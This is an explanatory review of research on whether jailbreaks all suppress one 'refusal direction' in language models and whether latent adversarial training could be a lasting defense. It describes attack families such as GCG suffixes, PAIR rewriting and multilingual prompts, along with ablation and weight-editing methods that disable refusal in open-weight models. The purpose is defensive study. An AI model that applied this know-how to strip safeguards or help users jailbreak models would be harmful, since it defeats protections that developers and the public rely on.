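# Do jailbreaks share one internal direction, and would that make latent adversarial training a durable defense?

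## The argument for a durable defense, and its terms

Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. People have found many jailbreaks since 2023, including strings of gibberish, stories, and long, polite conversations. Some researchers, including Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, report that these very different inputs all weaken one particular pattern in the model's internal numbers that is associated with refusal.

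If jailbreaks work by weakening the same internal pattern, a developer might not have to defend against them one at a time. The developer could train the model to refuse even when that pattern is weak, which might also stop jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The main technique for this is latent adversarial training (LAT). Whether LAT would be a durable defense depends on several separate claims, and on what "durable" means.

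### Refusal and jailbreaks

Suppose a school wants a tutoring model that explains algebra but won't write out finished homework. The developer pairs requests for finished homework with polite refusals, and ordinary algebra questions with helpful explanations. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on these pairs until it imitates them. The developer can also show the model a refusal and a finished worksheet for the same request and train it to prefer the refusal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, presents both kinds of data as the usual material of safety training, using bombs rather than homework as its example. The training data must include ordinary questions because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Even so, safety training often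 leaves some over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, so a low rate of successful attacks means little unless the over-refusal rate is also known.

A pupil who jailbreaks the tutor rewords the request but still wants the finished homework. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the attack as a transformation T that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge, usually another language model, decides that the answer fulfills P. The judge isn't shown T(P), because its wording can hide what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds by this test, so its accuracy depends on the judge. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked their automated judge by hand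 and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it had marked as successful may have been false positives.

Four families of attack turn up in most of the experiments:

- An optimized suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model takes as input) which a search algorithm assembles and appends to the request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the best-known algorithm.
- In a rewriting attack, a second language model rewords the request again and again, using the target's replies as feedback, until one version works.
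- Human templates are reusable framings that people write by hand, such as a role for the model to play, into which any request fits.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation and build up context gradually.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to raise or lower some output the most. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and gets back either the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token or only the finished text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge.

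An adaptive attacker knows what the defense is, redesigns the attack around it and puts in the effort that requires. NIST treats such attackers as a kind of white-box attacker, but Nasr and colleagues allow for them at every level of access to the model. The latter usage is more helpful here, because someone with only a chat window can read a paper about the defense and plan around it. Static evaluation, by contrast, tests a defense with attacks that were fixed in advance or designed without that defense in mind.

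### Directions inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind today's chat models, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. This list is the residual stream. Each layer computes two updates from it, one by attention (which brings in information from earlier tokens) and one by a small feed-forward network, and adds both to the list:

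h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

A model's activations are the values inside it while it processes an input. In this literature, the word usually refers to the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through the model's layers. Each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them, so what an early layer contributes tends to stay available to later ones.

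A list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry; in many models with seven or eight billion parameters, the lists have 4,096 entries. A direction is an arrow of length 1. The dot product of two arrows r and h, written r · h, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When r has length 1, the dot product is how far h extends along r. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both arrows. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

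Cosines in high dimensions are easy to misread because a value far above chance can still mean a small overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be well outside that range. But the squared cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For a cosine of 0.4, that share is 16%, and the remaining 84% is perpendicular.

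The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that stops refusal when removed and causes it when added. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models. When Arditi's group added the direction to the activations of Google's Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since qualified the single-direction result by measuring distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

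The usual estimate of this direction is the difference in means:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing d by its own length gives r. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts of each kind, and Yu and colleagues over 500. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses this method, but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two comparisons can give different directions. They agree to the extent that the model refuses all the harmful prompts and no others, which it fails to do when it is jailbroken or heavily over-refuses.

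Ablation removes an activation's component along r:

h′ = h − r (r · h)

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and four prompts gave the activations below. The harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Prompt B has h = (5, 5), so r · h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

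| Prompt | Activation h | r · h | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| B, harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| C, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| D, harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |

After ablation, A has exactly the same coordinates as C, and B the same as D. A later layer that received only these numbers could not distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one. The overlap is exact because the example has only two dimensions and convenient numbers. With thousands of dimensions, other differences between harmful and harmless prompts may well survive.

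Harmless prompts in the table average 1.4 along r, so plain ablation, which sets that component to zero, pushes a harmful prompt past the harmless ones. Yu and colleagues saw models degrade when they zeroed the component. In their analysis of attacks, they set it to the harmless average instead, which would put B at (1.64, 0.52).

Unlike an ablation, a real jailbreak can change more than the component along r. Suppose a jailbreak prompt moves B from (5, 5) to (2, 5). The shift is (−3, 0), and its cosine with −r is 0.6. The component along r falls by 1.8, from 7 to 5.2, but the activation also moves 2.4 at right angles to r. Either movement could be the reason the model complies.

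### Adversarial training, on inputs and on activations

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard mathematical form, for image classifiers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and E for the average over the data. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of alterations the attacker may make, for example all those that change no pixel by more than some small amount. In the inner problem (max), the attacker looks for the alteration that raises the loss most. In the outer problem (min), the developer adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that alteration.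 In practice, training alternates between these two steps many thousands of times.

If the loss stays small for the worst δ in S, then no alteration in S makes the model fail. Mądry and colleagues emphasized this guarantee, but it doesn't cover alterations outside S. It also assumes that the search has found the worst alteration, for which they had good experimental evidence but no proof.

Solving the inner problem takes a lot of compute when the attacks are text. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can, so an algorithm has to try out substitutions. Nasr and colleagues calculate that GCG needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize one 20-token suffix. A developer who wants to train on such suffixes has to repeat this kind of search many times, and the resulting model has been trained only against suffixes.

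LAT moves the search inside. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into output. The two objectives then differ by the place of one symbol:

Adversarial training: min over θ of the sum of max over δ of L( g( f(x + δ) ), y )

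LAT: min over θ of the sum of max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

In both, δ may be no longer than some limit ε. Activations are continuous, so gradients work on them directly. The versions of LAT differ mainly in how they pick δ. Some use the δ that raises the loss most. The targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues uses the δ most likely to produce a given harmful answer. Yu and colleagues remove the refusal direction instead of searching for δ. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these methods as choosing a vector, adding it to the activations at a fixed strength, and training the model to refuse anyway.

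One argument for latent adversarial training is that it takes relatively little compute. On Meta's Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, a method that trains on freshly searched GCG suffixes. The saving in hardware time was smaller but still large, at about 36-fold. By Yu and colleagues' count, removing a known direction takes about a tenth as many passes as Sheshadri and colleagues' method.

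LAT is also attractive because it needs no list of known attacks. Casper and colleagues reason that a model condenses its input, so the endless ways to word a request reduce to far fewer internal states that matter for the answer. A failure that is hard to find by trying inputs may therefore be easy to find by changing activations directly. They add that many activation patterns correspond to no possible input. They consider it a strength that LAT trains against these too, because this extends the search beyond the failures that developers know how to trigger.

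Training a model against internal states that never occur may make it perform worse in ordinary use. A wide search also doesn't mathematically guarantee that every jailbreak falls within the set of changes the model trained on, because a prompt can shift activations at many layers and token positions together, and by more than ε.

### The durability argument

Yu and colleagues hold that attacks "share a universal mechanism" and that a developer can train against it directly. Spelled out, the inference from a shared mechanism to a lasting defense, the durability argument for short, has four steps:

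1. Successful jailbreaks suppress the same direction in the model's activations, the refusal direction.
2. That suppression causes their success.
3. Training under that suppression makes the model refuse by other means.
4. Attackers cannot cheaply suppress those other means too.

Step 1 can be true even if step 2 is false. Models that are about to comply probably have similar internal states, whatever led them to comply, so the weak refusal component could be a symptom of compliance rather than its cause. To find out, researchers have to restore the component while leaving the jailbreak in place and see whether the model refuses again.

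Step 3 requires the model to have another way to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after ablation. The two-dimensional example had none, because ablation made the two kinds of prompt identical. In a real model, training under ablation pushes the network to find another trace of harmfulness, perhaps in other directions or in a combination that no single direction captures.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4, because the first two steps describe a model before defensive training and step 4 describes the different model that training produces. People found most known jailbreaks by attacking models with the original weak point, and attackers generally stop at the first thing that works. A mechanism common to all these jailbreaks might therefore be only the easiest way to attack those models. A defender can answer that if the trained model's refusals depend on many scattered features,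 one prompt will have trouble suppressing all of them, and that making attacks harder is valuable even if they remain possible. Settling this requires attacking the trained model, not just inspecting old jailbreaks.

"Cheaply" also needs a scale. Nasr and colleagues suggest a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors, and say that a defense that can be beaten within that limit lacks the kind of security cryptographers get from hard computations. Yu and colleagues argue only for the first three steps, and they warn that added robustness could make people overconfident.

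### Three senses of "durable"

Xu and colleagues call fine-tuning a durable form of robustness because it can resist a wide range of attacks without further upkeep. Researchers who work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to use "durable" in a much stronger sense, for safeguards that still work after people alter the model itself.

A defense can be durable against unseen attacks, meaning that the model refuses when the developer tests it with an attack left out of training. This is generalization in the ordinary machine-learning sense, and a static evaluation can show it because no attacker is adapting to the defense.

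A defense can be durable against adaptive attackers who can only send prompts, as when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Researchers often simulate these attackers by using white-box access to search for a prompt. This makes the test harsher, but the result still concerns this sense of durability because the attack itself is a prompt.

A defense can also be durable against people who hold the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. These people don't need a prompt. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users of closed models cannot reach weights or internal states, so attacks on either are a problem only for open models. Arditi and colleagues show that such an attack can be simple. Anyone who has r can replace every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − r (rᵀW), which has exactly the same effect as ablating r at every step.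 Fine-tuning is another route. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes one that takes fewer resources, in which people who run a model on their own machines alter its activations without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who hold the weights. They perturb activations in training to make the model robust to inputs.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the durability argument. Some of it comes from image classifiers, where researchers have studied universal perturbations (one small change that makes a classifier err on most images it is added to) and have a longer record of defenses and attacks. This evidence applies to language models only by analogy.

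| Evidence | Steps it can test | Sense of "durable" it can speak to |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to a model's activations | 2, in part: whether suppression is enough to stop refusal | People who hold the weights |
| Measurements of jailbreak prompts inside the model | 1, and also 2 where researchers restore the component | None directly |
| Training experiments against known attacks | 3 | Unseen attacks |
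| Comparisons of refusal before and after training | 3, and what an attacker would have to suppress for 4 | None directly |
| Universal perturbations in image classifiers | 1, 3 and 4, by analogy | Unseen attacks and adaptive attackers |
| Mathematical analysis of shared directions | Whether 4 follows from the other steps | Depends on the assumptions |
| Image-classifier defenses under adaptive attack | 4, by analogy | Adaptive attackers |
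| Adaptive attacks on latent-space defenses in language models | 4 | Adaptive attackers who send prompts |
| Red-teaming contests and deployed systems | 4, under realistic conditions | Adaptive attackers who send prompts |

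## Experiments that edit a model's activations

Researchers can test what a direction does by removing or adding it and seeing how the model responds. In the experiments below, they did this while models processed requests that contained no jailbreak wording. The results bear mainly on step 2 of the durability argument.

### Turning refusal off and on

The idea that refusal depends on a single direction comes largely from Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference in means at every layer and at each token that the chat format inserts between the user's request and the model's reply. They tested each of these candidate directions on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that worked best at stopping refusal when ablated and causing refusal when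 added, while otherwise changing the model little.

Arditi's group chose the direction for its effect on refusal, so that effect is unsurprising. It is more surprising that all 13 models had such a direction, and that it also worked on requests they had not used to choose it. They describe their result as an "existence proof" and their extraction method as probably not optimal. They did not show that other directions would fail to affect refusal.

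The main experiment in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested each model on 100 harmful requests, with and without ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token. The unedited models refused nearly all of the requests. After ablation, refusals dropped steeply and a separate classifier marked many of the answers as unsafe. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

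The effect was much less uniform on a second set of 159 harmful requests, where it depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation).

| Edited model | ASR with default system prompt | ASR without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
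| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Qwen's doesn't. Arditi's group suspect that the edited Llama 2 models kept refusing because they could still follow instructions. If so, these models had a second way to refuse that didn't need the refusal direction. Step 3 of the durability argument requires that training produce a similar second way to refuse.

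The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

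### More than one direction

Later work has qualified the picture of a single direction in two ways, by averaging over different prompts and by not averaging at all.

Joad and colleagues take the first approach in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed 11 directions, each from a different kind of request that models decline. The kinds included hate speech and crime, but also questions with missing information, requests beyond a model's abilities, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, which means that 16% to 36% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. A few pairs were almost perpendicular.

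Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect in all three models Joad's group tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused almost everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some led to warnings about the law, and others to reminders that the model isn't human.

The directions differed more clearly under ablation. In Gemma 2 9B, no direction computed from one kind of request undid more than 14% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 81%. The mixture also did best in Llama 3 8B (70%, against 39% for the next best) and in Qwen 7B (87% against 74%). The exact effect sizes are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Joad's group report a much stronger effect for their general safety direction than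 these pooled figures show. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so how much refusal one direction can remove depends a good deal on the prompts used to compute it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to search for a direction that met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions disabled refusal about as well as the difference in means and did less damage, lowering TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the gradient-based direction and to 52.8 with the difference in means. Some of the damage that Arditi's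 group saw probably came from the averaging, which picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts.

Wollschläger's group then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. They looked for perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ such that every mixture of them would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

Such a region is a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would subtract a direction that promotes refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger's group drew 256 random directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions did worse as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was smaller in larger Qwen models. The group suggest that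 a longer residual stream has room for more of these directions. The stream has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

Removing one direction can disable refusal even if other directions also carry it, so a cone containing infinitely many refusal directions is compatible with the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals add up to more than 4. A harmful request sets each signal to 3, for a total of 6, so the model refuses. Removing either signal leaves 3, and the model complies. An experimenter who tried removing only one signal would correctly report that this disables refusal, but would be wrong to conclude that the other signal does nothing.

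The second signal in this example adds no protection and gives an attacker another target. It would be a backup only if it could trigger refusal alone, say by rising to 5, and latent adversarial training is an attempt to make that kind of change. We can therefore learn little about an ordinary model's robustness by counting its refusal directions, because each one may be just another weak point.

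### Perpendicular is not the same as independent

Five perpendicular directions may also be fewer than five mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r untouched at that point in the network:

r · (h − v (v · h)) = r · h

But ablating v can also remove most of r, even though the two are perpendicular, because later layers compute their updates from what is left. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, for v, r and everything else, and a prompt gives (3, 1, 10). A later layer reads the first entry and adds twice its value to the second, which gives (3, 7, 10) and a cosine with r of 0.56. If an experimenter ablates v before that layer, the layer receives (0, 1, 10) and adds nothing, so the cosine with r is only 0.10.

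Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, ablated it, and tracked the activations of 128 harmful prompts through the layers. The difference-in-means direction weakened in the later layers. When they ablated the difference-in-means direction instead, the perpendicular direction weakened in the same way.

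They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer under study, ablating either one leaves the other as strong as before:

cos(h, u) = cos(h after ablating v, u)

cos(h, v) = cos(h after ablating u, v)

Here "h after ablating v" is the activation at that layer when v has also been removed from every earlier layer, so the comparison includes indirect effects like the one in the example. The search penalized differences between the two sides, measured only at the last token of harmful prompts. The directions it found are nearly independent in this sense.

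Even under this standard, the researchers found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference in means and of those found before it. Ablating any one of them produced more harmful answers than ablating a random direction. Each new direction was less effective than the last, either because the search had become harder or because few effective directions remained.

Wollschläger's group also ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each direction they added. At four it passed the rate for ablating the difference in means, and after that it rose only a little. Ablating several differences in means from different layers produced no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions contribute to refusal in different ways. This is a problem for step 1 if "the refusal direction" means the usual estimate, the difference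 in means. The four directions together disabled refusal more often than that estimate did, even though the researchers had selected each of them to leave it undisturbed. However, the evidence for this joint effect comes from one small model, and the group note that training all their directions toward the same target answers may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Other languages

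*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether the refusal direction is tied to English phrases such as "I'm sorry", in which case removing it should have little effect on refusals in Korean. The tests used harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. Removing a direction computed from English prompts sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every language that the models had previously refused in. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also worked, generally bringing compliance to around 90% or more in the three models used for that test. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

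Yoruba was the exception. Before any edit, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Even when languages share a direction, prompts in some of them evidently may not activate it.

This problem was milder in other languages, where harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups than in English. On a standard measure of separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. Harmful prompts that got an answer lay between the two groups. Wang's group computed the average difference in activations between these prompts and the harmful prompts that the model refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations of successful prompts restored refusal in nearly all cases, and adding it to those of refused prompts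 made 20% to 70% of them succeed. The difference contains more than the refusal direction, so the experiment doesn't establish which part mattered.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) extended the work to 18 languages and looked for the point at which refusal fails. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These worked well in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, where the models often failed to refuse. The activations contained information about the harm, but they didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The classifiers approached chance in the later layers only in languages with very little training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence than editing the activations would provide.

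### Recognizing harm and refusing it

The Minionese result makes sense if a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence for this. It compares activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing tokens. At the end of the request, harmful prompts grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the whole prompt, prompts grouped by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that the model accepted lay near the harmless ones.

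This gave Zhao and colleagues two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish them by refusals alone. Instead, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a question about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a question about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", pushing the model toward the wording of a refusal even though "No" here meant that the request could not cause harm.

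The distinction matters for step 3 because a model that has lost its refusal direction may still represent harm, and training could build a new refusal mechanism on that representation. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged even after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a method that extracts both directions and aims to couple them, so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. A new refusal mechanism might therefore have to draw on many signals, which would make it harder to train and perhaps harder to suppress.

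The harmfulness signal may be less separate from refusal than the low cosine suggests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 methods of detecting harmful prompts, many of which read a model's activations. Every method that did better than the model's own refusals was coupled to the refusal decision. Many harmful requests phrased as persuasion also got past the model, a separate safety classifier and the detector that Zhao's group built from the harmfulness signal. The model may barely detect harm in prompts like these, which would leave training little to build on.

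### Reasoning models and newer releases

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and this text becomes part of the input for the final answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, examined how this reasoning affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning, 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when they let it write new reasoning with the edit applied.

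They then stopped editing the activations but kept the new reasoning, and the model still complied with 48% of the requests. The written reasoning was therefore partly responsible for its compliance. The 94% is the most relevant figure because the model writes its own reasoning in ordinary use, and at that rate one direction was still nearly enough to disable refusal. The 39% suggests that reasoning written before a disturbance can protect the model against it. Yang's group tested only one model and shifted activations along the direction instead of ablating it at every layer, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Arditi's group. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that harmfulness and compliance directions also have different effects in another reasoning model, s1.1-7B.

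Newer models haven't consistently become harder to edit. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from several families, most of them with 22 to 32 billion parameters. After their refusal directions were removed, the newer releases had refusal rates between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older ones. None of the edits described here used the largest commercial models, whose weights are not public.

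### Whether a prompt can do what an edit does

Unlike ablation, a prompt can't cleanly remove a single direction, and it may weaken refusal at some layers but not others. Editing activations on ordinary requests therefore can't show how real jailbreaks work. Removing the refusal direction is enough to stop refusal, but a jailbreak might succeed without weakening that direction much. Arditi et al. did find that one adversarial suffix strongly suppressed it in one small model.

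Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a prompt could influence one of their independent directions, since the direction might have been a quirk of the network that no input affects. They searched for suffixes that would both weaken the direction and get the model to answer. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's strength and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

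This result bears most directly on step 4. If a developer trains a model to withstand the loss of the usual refusal direction, an attacker may be able to find a prompt that acts on another direction. The experiment doesn't show that this would succeed, because the model had received no defensive training. It also doesn't show that the independent direction alone accounts for the 36%, since the same suffixes may have weakened the usual direction too.

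## Measurements of jailbreak prompts inside the model

Researchers measure how a real jailbreak affects the refusal direction by running a harmful request with and without the jailbreak and comparing the activations. This tests step 1 of the durability argument. Restoring the refusal component during the attack tests step 2.

### How jailbreaks shift the activations

Yu and colleagues ran both experiments on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and applied four attacks: GCG suffixes, rewriting by a second language model (an algorithm called PAIR), a genetic algorithm that breeds prompts (AutoDAN), and a fixed set of human templates. For each attack and model, they kept only the requests for which the attack had succeeded. They then computed the average shift in the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn:

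s = (mean activation with the jailbreak) − (mean activation without it)

They measured the cosine between s and −r, the reversed refusal direction, at every layer. An attack that only suppressed the refusal direction would have a cosine of 1.

All four attacks shifted the activations toward −r in all three models, except in the earliest layers. The cosines were well above those for a control direction, which Yu's group computed from two random halves of their harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine scales on the group's charts end near 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and near 0.8 for Gemma 7B.

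At these cosines, much of a jailbreak's shift is outside the refusal direction. For example, if a jailbreak shifts an activation by 10 units with a cosine of 0.4, it moves the activation 4 units along −r and √(100 − 16), or about 9.2, units at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes up 84% of the shift's squared length, and would still make up three-quarters at a cosine of 0.5.

However, those 4 units may be most of the refusal signal. If harmful and harmless prompts are 5 units apart along r, the jailbreak has closed four-fifths of the gap. The cosine doesn't show how much of the refusal component is left, because it measures only how closely the shift aligns with r.

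Much of the other 84% is probably incidental. A jailbreak may wrap the request in a story or add a string of gibberish, and the model represents this extra text whether or not it affects refusal. Some of the sideways movement could still help the attack, but the cosine can't separate that part from the incidental part.

Averaging over prompts can also make an attack look simpler than it is. Suppose the refusal direction r is (1, 0) and an attack shifts two prompts by (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). Each shift has a cosine of 0.6 with −r, but their average is (−3, 0), which has a cosine of 1. If the shifts were (−6, 0) and (0, 4), the average would have a cosine of 0.83, even though the second prompt didn't move along r at all.

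If only successful prompts are kept, they may all show a weak refusal component simply because the model is complying, however each jailbreak works. Comparing them with failed prompts would be more informative, because if the failed prompts suppress the refusal direction just as much, suppression can't explain why the successful ones worked.

### Putting the refusal component back

Yu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by intervening. They reran the successful jailbreaks, but held the refusal component at its average for the original harmful requests:

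h′ = h − r (r · h) + r m

Here m is that average. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, a jailbreak moved prompt B to (2, 5), where its component along r was 5.2. The average component for the two harmful prompts was 6.4, so restoration would move the activation to (2.72, 5.96). This would return the component to a normal level for a harmful request but leave the sideways movement of 2.4 unchanged.

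Restoring the component sharply reduced the success of all four attacks in all three models. The rest of the shift was often larger, but it was evidently not enough for most of the attacks to work. This is the best evidence for step 2, because it shows that these attacks usually fail unless the component is low.

A jailbreak might weaken the refusal component directly, or it might hide the harmfulness of a request from the model, which would also leave the component weak. Restoring the component would produce a refusal in either case, so that result doesn't show that the attacks act on the refusal direction itself.

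This matters for step 3 because a jailbreak that hides the harm may also hide any other signs of harm that the model learns to rely on.

The restoration test also lacks a useful control, because Yu's group did not report what happens when they hold a random direction fixed. In a similar experiment described below, subtracting a random vector of the same length stopped about 30% to 45% of previously successful jailbreaks, so some jailbreaks evidently fail under almost any disturbance. It's therefore unclear how much of the drop in the restoration test is specific to refusal.

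Yu's group checked that the intervention left the models coherent. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by at most 0.8 points, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by at most 0.17 on a ten-point scale. The MT-Bench result is a little puzzling, because when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to harmless requests, their models refused them. Holding the component at the level it has for harmful requests should therefore have ruined the MT-Bench conversations. Refusal rates on harmless requests under the intervention would help explain the difference, but Yu's group don't give them.

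### How a suffix weakens the signal

Arditi and colleagues studied one GCG-style suffix in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

At the last token, harmful requests had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. It stayed high when the researchers added a random suffix, but dropped to about the level of harmless requests when they added the adversarial suffix. Because the random suffixes didn't have this effect, extra text alone can't explain the drop.

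The researchers then traced the drop to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. The eight heads that normally add most to the refusal direction contributed much less when the adversarial suffix was present. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but they now attended mainly to the suffix and drew less information from the request.

Arditi's group acknowledge that their analysis covers only one suffix in one small model. They also note that their finding contrasts with earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

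### Six attacks on unmodified models

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) extended the measurement to six attacks. Four were of the same types that Yu's group used. The other two were PAP, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, and FlipAttack, which scrambles their word order. In models without defensive training, all six lowered the average cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

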